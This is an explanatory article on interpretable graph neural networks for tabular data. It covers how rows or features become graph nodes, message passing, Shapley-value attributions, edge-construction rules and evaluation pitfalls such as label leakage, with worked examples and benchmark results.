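# Interpretable graph neural networks for tabular data: how rows and features are turned into graphs and what explanations they yield

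## Tables, graph neural networks and explanations

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that consist of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as atoms and their chemical bonds, or researchers and the papers they wrote together. Most records kept by hospitals, banks and factories are tables, which show no such links, but researchers have developed several ways to turn tables into graphs and train graph neural networks on them. Some designers call their models interpretable because each prediction comes with a score for every feature, a graph of how the features interact, or a list of stored cases that influenced it. Judging such an explanation requires knowing what the nodes and edges represent, how the network computes with them, and what quantity the explanation gives.

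### Tables and boosted trees

A table has one row for each case (a patient, a loan, a house) and one column for each recorded property. The columns a model takes as input are its features. Numerical features, such as age or income, have an order and a scale. Categorical features, such as blood group or country, are usually labels with neither. The target column holds the value the model must predict. *Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data Learning* (Li, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) writes such a dataset as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ lists the d feature values of row i and yᵢ is its target. The task is classification when y is one of a few classes and regression when y is a number.

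New models for tabular data are usually compared with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree runs each case through a chain of yes-or-no tests on single features (age above 60? systolic pressure below 120?) and gives the same prediction for all cases that end at the same leaf. Gradient boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. The method is more than two decades old. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, credit its popularity to modern implementations, chiefly XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, that handle categorical and missing values and scale to large tables.

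Part of the reason trees did so well for so long is known. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main experiments, and trees came out ahead at every tuning budget. They then altered the data to find out why. Smoothing out sharp jumps in the target function reduced the trees' accuracy considerably but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that real tables contain irregular patterns that the networks were missing anyway. Useless columns also harmed plain neural networks more than trees. A tree splits on one column at a time, which suits tables because their individual columns carry meaning, whereas a plain network learns equally well from the original columns and from a rotated mixture of them. There is no reason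 to expect a graph neural network to escape these difficulties merely because its input is a graph.

Trees are no longer the strongest models everywhere. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, showed that neural networks had caught up with trees when given larger time budgets and ensembling, and that tabular foundation models excelled on smaller tables. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts without further training. By September 2026, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in TabArena's top ten was either such a model or a highly optimised system that tunes and combines models automatically. On TabArena's rating scale, a default random forest, an older kind of tree ensemble, scores 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,676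 for its own foundation model, which placed it only eleventh among 99 entries.

Results are more mixed outside the standard benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues ran models without tuning on 3,030 datasets and found that none dominated. In *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 datasets, trees and conventional networks still beat the open foundation models on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training set, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs has since narrowed those gaps, but tuned ensembles of conventional networks still lead on such data. Boosted trees therefore remain a fair minimum baseline for graph models, but a graph model that only matches XGBoost is not among the best models in late 2026.

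### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix is a square table with one row and one column per node, in which the entry aᵢⱼ gives the strength of the edge between nodes i and j, and zero means no edge. Take one patient with three features, age, blood pressure and blood sugar, each in standard deviations from the average, and make each feature a node. The patient's values are 1, 2 and −1. Suppose the adjacency matrix is this:

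| | Age | Blood pressure | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blood sugar | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The ones on the diagonal are self-loops, edges from a node to itself.

The network computes in layers. In each layer every node updates its representation (a number or a list of numbers, at the start simply the feature value) from its own representation and those of its neighbours. This step is message passing. Alkhatib, Ennadir and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, the paper that introduced the self-explaining model IGNNet, write it in this form:

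hᵢ′ = σ( w · ( aᵢᵢhᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼ ) )

Here hᵢ is the old representation of node i and hᵢ′ the new one, the sum runs over the neighbours j, w stands for weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With w = 1 and ReLU, one layer gives the patient these new values:

- Age: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0
- Blood pressure: 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.3
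- Blood sugar: 1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0

Half of the new value at the age node comes from blood pressure. With self-loops of 5, the age node would instead hold 6, of which 5 comes from age. With the original weights, a second layer changes the age node's value to 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 3.15. If the patient's blood sugar had been 0 instead of −1, this value would have been 3.25. No edge joins age to blood sugar, but blood sugar affects the age node through blood pressure. In general, after K layers a node holds information from all nodes up to K steps away.

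In practice, networks keep a list of numbers at each node, so w becomes a matrix. They also often rescale the edges by dividing each aᵢⱼ by the square root of the product of the two nodes' total edge weights. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described at least eight earlier models as cases of this general scheme, using three learned functions, one that forms the messages, one that updates the nodes and one that reads out a result.

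Graph neural networks differ in how they set edge weights and how they combine a node's own information with its neighbours'. In *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*, Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024) distinguish convolutional networks, whose weights usually depend only on the graph, from attentional ones, which compute each weight from the representations of the two nodes it connects. They also find that the way information is combined matters at least as much as the weights. Adding a node's representation to those of its neighbours tends to help when neighbours are similar and hurt when they are not, while concatenating them tends to do the opposite. This matters for tables because their edges have to be constructed and may not connect similar nodes.

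### One prediction per node or one per graph

So far the network has produced three numbers for one patient. The readout turns these final node representations into a single prediction for the whole graph, and it can be as simple as a sum. The three values after one layer add up to 4.3. If the model then subtracts a learned constant of 4 and applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, the predicted risk is 0.57.

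In a feature graph, the nodes are the columns of the table. Each record supplies the node values for its own graph, and the network makes one prediction per graph. In a row graph, the nodes are the records, and the edges link related or similar records. A table of 5,000 patients becomes one graph with 5,000 nodes, and the network predicts a label at each node without a readout over the whole graph.

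A model that uses a feature graph with fixed edges and fixed trained weights is row-local, meaning that the prediction for one patient does not change when other patients join or leave the table. Boosted trees are also row-local. In a row graph, a patient's predicted risk can change when a similar patient is added. Whether the test rows were in the graph during training also matters. Tanis and colleagues call learning transductive when all the test data except their labels are available during training, and inductive when none of them are. A hospital that wants predictions for patients it has not yet admitted needs inductive learning.

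### Kinds of explanation

An explanation may be local, concerning one prediction, or global, concerning the whole model. In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the coefficient βᵢ is a global explanation of feature i because it applies to every case. The product βᵢxᵢ is a local explanation because it gives the amount that the feature adds in one case. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* and point out that the local explanation assumes a comparison with a case in which xᵢ equals zero.

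Both kinds above work at the level of features. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Instance-level explanations use other cases instead. For example, a model might predict that a patient will relapse because five similar earlier patients relapsed. Alkhatib and colleagues describe an earlier graph network that labels a node by its similarity to labelled nodes and presents the most similar ones as the explanation. Row graphs suit instance-level explanations and feature graphs suit attributions, though other pairings are possible.

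Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Post-hoc methods probe a finished model, often without any knowledge of its inner workings, while a model that explains itself by design produces the explanation as it computes the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Alkhatib and colleagues favour explanation by design because post-hoc explanations often take a lot of computation and are not guaranteed to reflect the model. The usual objection has been that models built to explain themselves are less accurate. They may also fall short of being interpretable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, and a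 network can output a score for every feature without meeting that standard.

### The Shapley value

The most common yardstick for feature attributions comes from game theory. Imagine a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work, and suppose that the profit v(S) is known for every possible group S. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the full profit among the employees. Let them arrive one at a time and credit each with the rise in profit at the moment of arrival, then average over all orders of arrival. For employee i among d employees this amounts to

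φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S without i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group is present when i arrives.

When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. The model cannot run without a value for every feature, including those that have not yet "arrived", and the simplest solution is to take the missing values from a reference case, called the baseline. For example, with the model f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, the case (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the prediction is 3 for the case and 0 for the baseline, so there are 3 units to divide. If x₁ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ arrives first, it adds nothing because x₁ is still 0, and x₁ then adds 3. The average is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for x₁ and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for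 x₂. The rule splits the product term x₁·x₂, which equals 1 in this case, equally between the two features.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: they sum to the prediction minus the baseline output, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets less credit. The Shapley values are unique only for a given v, which depends on how a feature's absence is defined.

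The attributions depend on the chosen baseline. For the same model and case, the baseline (0, 1) gives 3 and 0, because x₂ no longer differs from its reference, and (0.5, 0.5) gives 1.375 and 0.375. Both sets are correct, but they compare the case with different baselines. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the results can be with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for all three. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model.

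Many practitioners therefore average over a set of background rows instead of using a single baseline. They must also choose whether to draw the absent values from the data regardless of the features present (marginal Shapley values) or only from cases compatible with them (conditional Shapley values). The marginal version may run the model on impossible patients, such as one with a very high weight and a very low body mass index. The conditional version avoids such patients, but it requires estimating many conditional distributions and can credit a feature that the model never uses. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

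Cost is a separate problem. The exact formula needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ groups of features, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values for any model by regression. It samples groups of features, runs the model on each with the absent values taken from background data, and fits a linear function with one coefficient per feature to the outputs. A group of s features out of d has the weight

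(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

in the fit, where C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. With four features, a group of one or three has weight 0.25 and a group of two has 0.125, so nearly empty and nearly full groups count most. The empty and the full group would have infinite weight, which in practice means that the coefficients must add up exactly to the prediction minus the baseline output.

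In the two-feature case above, only two equally weighted groups remain: x₁ alone, with output 2, and x₂ alone, with output 0. The best-fitting coefficients that add up to 3 are 2.5 and 0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. With thirty features and a few thousand sampled groups, the result is an estimate. KernelSHAP in its usual form also fills in absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, so it estimates marginal Shapley values.

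### Faithful to the model, true of the data, plausible to a person

An explanation may be called "right" because it reflects what the model used, because it describes the real-world process that produced the data, or because it looks sensible to someone who knows the subject. It can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Attributions can add up to the correct total without being faithful. In the worked case, swapping the attributions 0.5 and 2.5 between the features still gives a total of 3. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, divide faithfulness into two parts for explanations that pick out a piece of the input. Such an explanation is sufficient if keeping that piece preserves the prediction however the rest changes,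 and necessary if changing that piece changes the prediction. For example, if a bank's model approves a loan when the income is high or the collateral is large, and an applicant has both, "high income" is a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one. Azzolin and colleagues prove that graph networks that extract their own explanations can also produce explanations that are sufficient but not necessary. For a classifier that answers yes whenever a graph contains an edge, the smallest sufficient explanation is a single edge. In a triangle, the answer stays yes when that edge is removed because two others remain, so the explanation has zero necessity and, by their definition, zero faithfulness.

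An explanation can be true to the model without being true to the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, as they must for an input the model lacks. Conditional Shapley values gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model has. The better choice depends on the purpose. For loan applicants, the researchers ranked features by each type of Shapley value and set them to their average values one by one. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster, so it would suit an applicant who has to satisfy that model. When the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional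 ranking recovered more of the 40.

Even an attribution that follows the data closely describes association. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. For example, setting an income field to its average shows what the model would output, but not what would happen to a borrower who got a raise.

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to obtain and the least informative about the model. Lundberg and Lee offered agreement with human intuition, measured in user studies, as one argument for their method. Such agreement is informative for simple models that people can work through by hand, but for a large network nobody knows the right answer in advance. For example, a model might predict pneumonia mostly from a code for the ward where the X-ray was taken. An explanation that named age and oxygen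 level would satisfy a doctor but be wrong about the model. If the explanation named the ward code instead, it would look absurd, but the hospital would learn from it that the model should not be in use.

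## Making rows into nodes, and when that helps

A table has no edges between its rows, so a row graph needs a rule for drawing them. The rule matters because, in message passing, each row receives information from the rows linked to it. Common rules link rows with similar features, rows that share a value, or rows that a random forest treats alike.

Guo, Quan and colleagues (2021), in *TabGNN*, use a table of real loan applications as their example. Five of its rows have a known outcome:

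| Row | Time | Education | Age | City | Amount | Overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:09 | 1 | 49 | 51 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 23:32 | 2 | 29 | 98 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 21:05 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 1,500 | 1 |
| 4 | 21:26 | 2 | 36 | 203 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 21:23 | 1 | 26 | 80 | 1,500 | 1 |

Education and city are codes for categories. The target, Overdue, records whether the borrower repaid in time.

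### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour method computes the distance between every two rows over some chosen columns, then links each row to the k rows closest to it. With age and amount as the columns, Euclidean distance and k = 1, a difference of 500 in the amount outweighs any difference in age, so the method links people who asked for the same amount. The edges are 1–4, 2–4 and 3–5. If the lender records the same amounts in thousands, that difference becomes 0.5 and age almost entirely determines the links. The edges are then 1–4, 2–3, 2–5 and 3–4, so only 1–4 remains from the first graph, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

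Practitioners therefore usually rescale the columns first. Dividing age and amount by their standard deviations restores the first graph here. But equal scaling also gives a useless column the same influence as a useful one, and in a wide table the useless columns can dominate the distance. Li and colleagues noticed that studies of row graphs tend to use narrow tables, with upper limits between 20 and 64 features in the studies they cite.

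The number of neighbours, k, is a compromise. With k = 1 the first graph splits into two pieces, and no information can pass between them. A large k links rows that have little in common. Every row also gets k neighbours however far away they are, so the 49-year-old in row 1 has an edge to someone thirteen years younger. A distance threshold would leave row 1 with no edges, but it can give a row in a crowded region hundreds of neighbours, and there is often no principled way to set it. Comparing every pair of rows can also take too much computation, since 100,000 rows form about five billion pairs.

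A quick check on a finished graph is its homophily, the average share of a row's neighbours that have the same label as the row. The first graph scores 0.7. In the second, every edge joins a borrower labelled 1 to one labelled 0, so it scores 0. Low homophily is usually a bad sign, though a network could learn from the second graph that neighbours have opposite labels. Mueller, Starck and colleagues (2024), in *Are Population Graphs Really as Powerful as Believed?*, therefore also measured whether rows of the same class have a similar mix of labels among their neighbours and rows of different classes have different mixes. The second graph scores perfectly on this measure. Both checks need labels, so they should use only the training rows.

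Linking similar rows does not always help. Mueller and colleagues linked similar patients in five medical datasets, ranging from 65 COVID patients to 6,406 people who had had brain scans. Graph networks did no better than simple baselines such as random forests and linear models, whether the researchers fixed the edges in advance or let the network adapt them during training. Graph networks could beat the baselines when a dataset came with its own graph. The researchers suspect that the constructed edges added no valuable information. This is plausible because an edge computed from the features repeats, in a coarser form, what the features already contain.

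### Edges between rows that share a value

Linking rows with the same education code gives a third graph for the same five borrowers:

| Rule | Edges | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, amount as recorded | 1–4, 2–4, 3–5 | 0.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, amount in thousands | 1–4, 2–3, 2–5, 3–4 | 0 |
| Same education | 1–3, 1–5, 2–4, 3–5 | 1 |

This five-row example shows how much the graph depends on the rule for connecting rows. The education graph shares two edges with the first nearest-neighbour graph and none with the second. Five rows are too few to support conclusions about lending in general.

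TabGNN uses several relations between rows and gives each its own edge type. Guo and colleagues suggest starting with identifiers, such as a user ID, and then trying important categorical columns, numerical columns cut into intervals, and combinations of columns. For each relation, an attention network combines a row's representation with those of its neighbours. A second attention step then sums the results, giving each relation a weight that is the same for all rows.

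On one private loan dataset, one type of edge joined people in the same city and another joined people at most two years apart in age. Guo and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). Either type alone gave an AUC of about 0.898, and using both gave 0.914. When they merged the two into a single type, the best AUC fell to 0.897. On Home Credit, a public loan dataset, adding a second type of edge raised AUC by only about 0.002.

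Feeding TabGNN's row representations into the company's existing prediction system improved the results on all eleven datasets, for example from 0.730 to 0.741 on Home Credit. However, nine of the eleven are private. No experiment removed all the edges while keeping the rest of the network, so some of the gain may come from adding a neural network rather than from the neighbours. Training took almost three times as long on the two datasets that Guo and colleagues timed.

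Shared-value edges are useful when neighbouring rows serve as the explanation of a prediction, because the reason for each edge is easy to state. Their main weakness is that values can be too rare or too common. In the loan table every city is different, so city produces no edges, while a value shared by 1,000 rows produces 499,500 edges. Numerical columns need intervals, but their borders can separate people aged 30 and 31 while joining people aged 25 and 30. A rule such as "at most two years apart" avoids this. Missing values can also create false relations. TabGNN codes a missing category as one extra value, so if such a column defines edges, all the rows with nothing recorded in it become neighbours.

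### Random-forest proximities

*Random-Forest-Induced Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Learning* (Chen, Farokhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a random forest to determine which rows are similar. The method fits the forest to the training rows, then runs every row through all the trees and records the leaf it reaches in each. The proximity of two rows is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Two rows that share a leaf in two out of three trees have a proximity of 0.67, so they get an edge if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. A graph convolutional network is then trained on this graph.

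Linking rows that share leaves in a random forest avoids much of the trouble with distances. Trees split on one column at a time, so units do not matter, and they rarely split on a useless column. The drawback is that the forest is fitted to the training labels. Each tree trains on a random sample of rows drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the training set. If the tree grows until every leaf contains a single class, rows in its sample with different labels cannot share a leaf. The graph therefore separates the classes more cleanly among the training rows than among new ones.

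Two other proximities are meant to correct for this. The out-of-bag version counts only the trees whose samples contained neither row. The version called RF-GAP weights each shared leaf by its contents:

p(i, j) = (1 / |Sᵢ|) · Σ_t cⱼ(t) / |Mᵢ(t)|

The sum runs over Sᵢ, the trees trained without row i. |Mᵢ(t)| is the number of training entries in row i's leaf, counting repeats, and cⱼ(t) is how many of those entries are row j. Suppose two trees trained without row i. In one, row i's leaf holds four entries, two of which are row j. In the other, none of the entries in row i's leaf are row j. The proximity is then (2/4 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The formula always gives two test rows a proximity of zero, because neither was in any training sample. Chen and colleagues therefore treat two test rows as close if both are close to the same training rows.

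The three versions were compared on 36 datasets by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The original proximity averaged 0.827, RF-GAP 0.798 and the out-of-bag version 0.797. The differences could be much larger on individual datasets. On Nomao, which has 34,465 records about places, the original version scored 0.966 and RF-GAP 0.595. The best thresholds were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5.

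The method came first on 18 of the 36 datasets, but that count uses whichever of its three versions had the best test score on each dataset. The original proximity alone came first on 11. The comparison with trees is also doubtful. On data from a Portuguese bank, the random forest scores 0.510 and a plain neural network 0.847, a gap so large that the two scores may be different kinds of F1.

### Rows joined to value nodes

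One can also add a node for every value and link each row to the values it contains, instead of linking rows to each other. In the loan example, rows 1, 3 and 5 would join a node for education 1, and rows 2 and 4 a node for education 2. A value that 1,000 rows share needs 1,000 edges instead of 499,500, but information takes two layers to travel from one row to another. Li and colleagues describe a related design in which each column has a single node and the value becomes the weight of the edge. This design can use numbers without cutting them into intervals, and it leaves out the edge when a value is missing.

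The designer still has to decide which columns get value nodes. Cucumides and Geerts (2026), in *AutoGrable*, propose a way to choose them before training any network. A set of columns divides the rows into groups that agree on all of them. If the groups are too coarse, they mix different labels. If they are too fine, the network can memorise rows without learning anything general. City in the loan table separates the labels perfectly, but every group has one member. Cucumides and Geerts therefore give each set of columns the score

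J = R + λ · (1/n) · Σ_u √N_u

and look for the lowest. R is the error on held-out rows when the prediction for each comes from the label frequencies in its group, N_u is the number of training rows in group u, n is the total number of training rows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the five borrowers the penalty term (before multiplying by λ) is √5/5 = 0.45 with no column selected, (√3 + √2)/5 = 0.63 for education and 1 for city. A column earns its place only if it lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty. If none does, the method builds no edges, which none of the rival methods in their comparison could do.

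Finding the exact best set of columns is impractical, so the search adds or removes one column at a time. Starting with all the columns is slower than starting with none, but it is less likely to miss pairs of columns that are informative only together.

### Targets that depend on other rows

A row-local model ignores the rest of the table, so it cannot represent a target that changes when other rows arrive. Cucumides and Geerts (2026), in *Grables*, study four such targets, each with a counterpart in fraud detection:

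- **Unique:** no other row has this value (a customer's first purchase from a merchant).
- **Count:** at least N other rows share this value (a card in heavy use).
- **Double:** another row shares this value and also meets some condition (the same card, used from a flagged internet address).
- **Diamond:** a single other row shares two values with this one (the same merchant and the same address).

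In all four cases, adding rows can change the right answer for an existing row, so no row-local model, however large, can represent them.

In a row-value graph, message passing can compute *unique* and *count* in two layers. In the first, each value node counts its rows by summing their messages, and in the second, it sends that count to the target row. The network must sum the messages rather than average them, because one row and six identical rows give the same average. *Double* takes three layers. In the first, the other row receives messages from its own value nodes that determine whether it meets the condition. In the next two, that result passes through the shared value node to the target row. If the target row also meets the condition, the network must check that the shared node has at least two such rows, since one is the target.

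Diamond is out of reach. Compare two tables of card payments, and ask about row r in each:

| Table | Row | Merchant | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | r | A | X |
| First | s | A | X |
| Second | r | A | X |
| Second | s₁ | A | Y |
| Second | t | B | Y |
| Second | s₂ | B | X |

In the first table, row s shares both values with r, so the answer is yes. In the second, s₁ shares the merchant and s₂ shares the address, but no single row shares both, so the answer is no. The first graph is a ring of four nodes and the second a ring of eight. In both, every row is connected to one merchant node and one address node, and every value node is connected to two rows. If all nodes of the same type (row, merchant or address) start out identical, they receive the same messages at every layer, whichever graph they are in. The network must therefore give r the same answer in both tables, so it is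 wrong in one of them.

The remedy is to add a node to the graph for every combination of merchant and address, so that diamond becomes a simple count at that node. The proof also depends on value nodes having no identity of their own. It does not strictly apply to the network in the experiments, which gives each value node a fixed random vector.

Ordinary feature engineering can handle some of these tasks. A column counting the rows with the same card would let LightGBM solve unique and count, and a column counting merchant–address pairs would let it solve diamond. But someone has to know which columns to add. If rows can be linked by k columns, there are about kᴸ different chains of L steps, or 1,000 for ten columns and three steps. Cucumides and Geerts see these longer patterns as the main reason to use a learned graph network.

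### What the networks learned in practice

Cucumides and Geerts generated artificial card transactions, 8,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and labelled them according to the four patterns, with two versions of count. They trained a graph network on the row-value graph and compared it with several tabular models, including LightGBM and the tabular foundation model TabPFN-2.5. The figures are AUC:

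| Pattern | LightGBM | TabPFN-2.5 | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 0.566 | 0.823 | 0.997 |
| Count, more than a threshold | 0.889 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Count, exactly a given number | 0.675 | 0.340 | 0.988 |
| Double | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.887 |
| Diamond | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.899 |

On unique, LightGBM performed close to chance, while the graph network was almost perfect. On diamond, the gap was small, and the graph network's F1 score was slightly lower than LightGBM's.

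LightGBM scores surprisingly well on count and diamond for a model that cannot represent either, because the labels correlate with features of the row itself. For example, the most frequent values in the training data are also the most frequent in the test data, so a model can memorise them. Cucumides and Geerts therefore built a stress test in which such correlations no longer help. Values that were frequent in training fall below the threshold for count, and neither half of the double pattern predicts the label on its own.

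Without retraining, the row-local models dropped sharply on all five tasks. The graph network kept its high F1 scores on unique and both versions of count, and dropped on diamond, as expected from the theory. It also dropped on double, even though it can represent that task. In the original data, rows that contained the flagged value themselves were often positive, and the network had learned this shortcut instead of using information from other rows.

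Irrelevant columns can also interfere. On real transactions from an online retailer, the graph network's F1 score for exact counting was 0.171 when the graph included all columns and 1.000 when it included only the relevant ones.

The models in these experiments had different information. The graph network received the whole test table, LightGBM received one row at a time with no count column, and TabPFN received the training table and the row being predicted. The results show what access to other rows makes possible, but not whether a graph network uses that access better than a well-prepared tabular model would.

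The case study on relbench-trial comes closer to that question. It is a database of clinical trials with 15 linked tables, and the task is a yes-or-no prediction about each study. Cucumides and Geerts report these test AUCs:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Relational graph network on the whole database | 0.6860 |
| LightGBM on the table of studies | 0.7009 |
| Graph network on the row-value graph of that table | 0.7151 |
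| Trees with both sets of graph representations | 0.7486 |

The relational network, which links rows in different tables when one refers to another, did worse than LightGBM on a single table. The best result came from a hybrid that trained tree models on the original columns and the representations from two graph networks, one for the database and one for the row-value graph.

The 0.0477 gap between LightGBM and the best hybrid reflects a different choice of trees as well as the added graphs. The hybrid's trees are the best model or ensemble that an automatic tool, AutoGluon, could find, and Cucumides and Geerts give no score for those trees without graph features. Comparisons among the hybrids isolate the effect of the graph features better. The hybrid with only the row-value representations scored 0.7241, and adding the database graph raised the score by 0.0245. A hybrid that used the mean,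 minimum and maximum of neighbouring rows' values, with no graph network, scored 0.7254, slightly more than the one with learned row-value representations.

Hybrids also beat both their components on five other prediction tasks from relational databases. On nine standard tables from TabArena, where the target has no built-in dependence on other rows, the same treatment changed AUC by −0.6% to +4.9%, and six of the nine changes were smaller than 1%.

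### Which rows and labels the model may see

A row graph needs other rows at prediction time, and which rows it gets can decide the outcome. A model that receives only one row is row-local, whatever its architecture. TabPFN receives the new row together with the training table. In the *Grables* experiments, the graph network received a whole new table and scored its rows together.

The difference matters for targets such as count. Suppose a model must predict whether a card appears at least a set number of times in the training table plus one new row. The new row flips the label only if the card was exactly one short, so for most cards the model can repeat the label it has memorised. When Cucumides and Geerts tested this arrangement, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.997 on cards whose label stayed the same and 0.497 on those whose label flipped. An evaluation should therefore give the model the same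 kind of context it will have in use. A fraud model trained on daily tables will get lower counts from an hourly one, and a patient who arrives alone has neighbours only in the stored records.

Edges can also carry information that would not be available when the model is used, most obviously information from the future. TabGNN avoids this by making every edge run from the earlier row to the later one, so the education edges in the loan table become 3→1, 3→5, 1→5 and 4→2. This works as long as the nodes hold only what the applicants wrote on their forms. If the nodes also held the outcomes, the edge 3→5 would leak future information, because nobody at 21:23 could know whether a loan requested at 21:05 would be repaid.

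The random-forest method is transductive, meaning that the test rows, without their labels, are in the same graph as the training rows while the network trains. Its scores therefore do not show how the model would treat rows that arrive later, one by one. In the *Grables* experiments on single tables, Cucumides and Geerts built separate graphs for training, validation and testing, which kept the test rows out of training. The network still scored all the test rows together, so its predictions could depend on which test rows were present.

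Labels can leak into the graph when the edges are built. A forest trained on the test labels will link test rows to others of the same class. The same problem arises in cross-validation unless the forest is refitted for each fold, because the validation labels would otherwise affect the edges used to predict them. A column recorded after the event can leak labels just as badly. For example, linking loans that went to the same debt collector would reveal that they had defaulted.

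When the row nodes of a row-value graph store the known labels, a label can even return to its own row. For example, the first layer passes a row's label to its city node, and the second passes it back. If no other row has that city, the label returns without being mixed with other labels, and the network can reach a very low training error by copying it. New rows have no label to copy, so the network fails on them. The usual remedy is to hide, in each training step, the labels of the rows being predicted.

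Connecting rows that share a user ID helps if the model will make predictions for users who are already in the training data. If the model is meant for new users, a random split will overstate its accuracy, because many test rows will have a neighbour from the same user in the training set. Keeping all of a user's rows on the same side of the split avoids this.

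## Making features into nodes, and whether the learned edges mean anything

A feature graph can handle a new patient without linking them to other patients, but the designer still has to decide which columns to connect. Several designers also present the finished adjacency matrix as an explanation, in which a strong edge between age and blood pressure supposedly means that the two features interact. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) compared such edges with known true graphs and found almost no agreement. The implications of this result depend on how the edges arise and on what "interact" means.

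### Where the edges come from

The default is to connect every feature to every other. Ten features form 45 pairs and 129 features form 8,256, so computation grows quickly with the number of features. Leaving edges out would reduce computation and might remove noise, but even ten features allow 2⁴⁵ different graphs, about 35 trillion, which is too many to try.

The simplest way to choose edges between features is by correlation. The designer computes it for every pair of columns in the training rows, then either uses it as the edge weight or joins the pairs above a threshold. IGNNet and its successor IGNH also use fixed edges based on statistical association. The method needs no labels, and anyone can recompute an edge to check it. However, ordinary correlation detects only linear relations and doesn't account for the target.

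Edges can also come from domain knowledge. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *T2G-FORMER*. Height and weight together indicate physique, and weight and blood pressure together indicate cardiovascular health, so each pair should be connected. Height and blood pressure should not be connected to each other, and the level of HIV antibodies should not be connected to anything. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *Table2Graph* that a hand-made graph can omit real links or include false ones, and that it is useless for any other table. Nobody can draw a graph by hand for some tables, such as Criteo, a standard advertising dataset whose 39 columns have no names.

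Most recent models therefore learn the edges, adjusting them during training along with everything else to reduce the prediction error.

### Four models that learn their edges

Fi-GNN (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2019) is designed to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. For each record, the network computes a score for every ordered pair of features from their representations. A softmax then turns the scores of each node's edges into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, become 0.73 and 0.27. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so they cannot show that none of a feature's relations matters. Two scores of −5 give weights of 0.5 each, and so do two scores of 5.

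An edge's weight only partly determines the message sent along it. Matrices specific to the two features also transform the message and can shrink or enlarge it. A weight of 0.8 on a message of size 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a message of size 2 contributes 0.4. When Li, Cui and colleagues removed one component at a time, these matrices mattered more for accuracy than the edge weights, but their explanation shows only the weights. A self-attention layer in their model also mixes the features before the graph network, so a node may contain information from features to which it has no edge.

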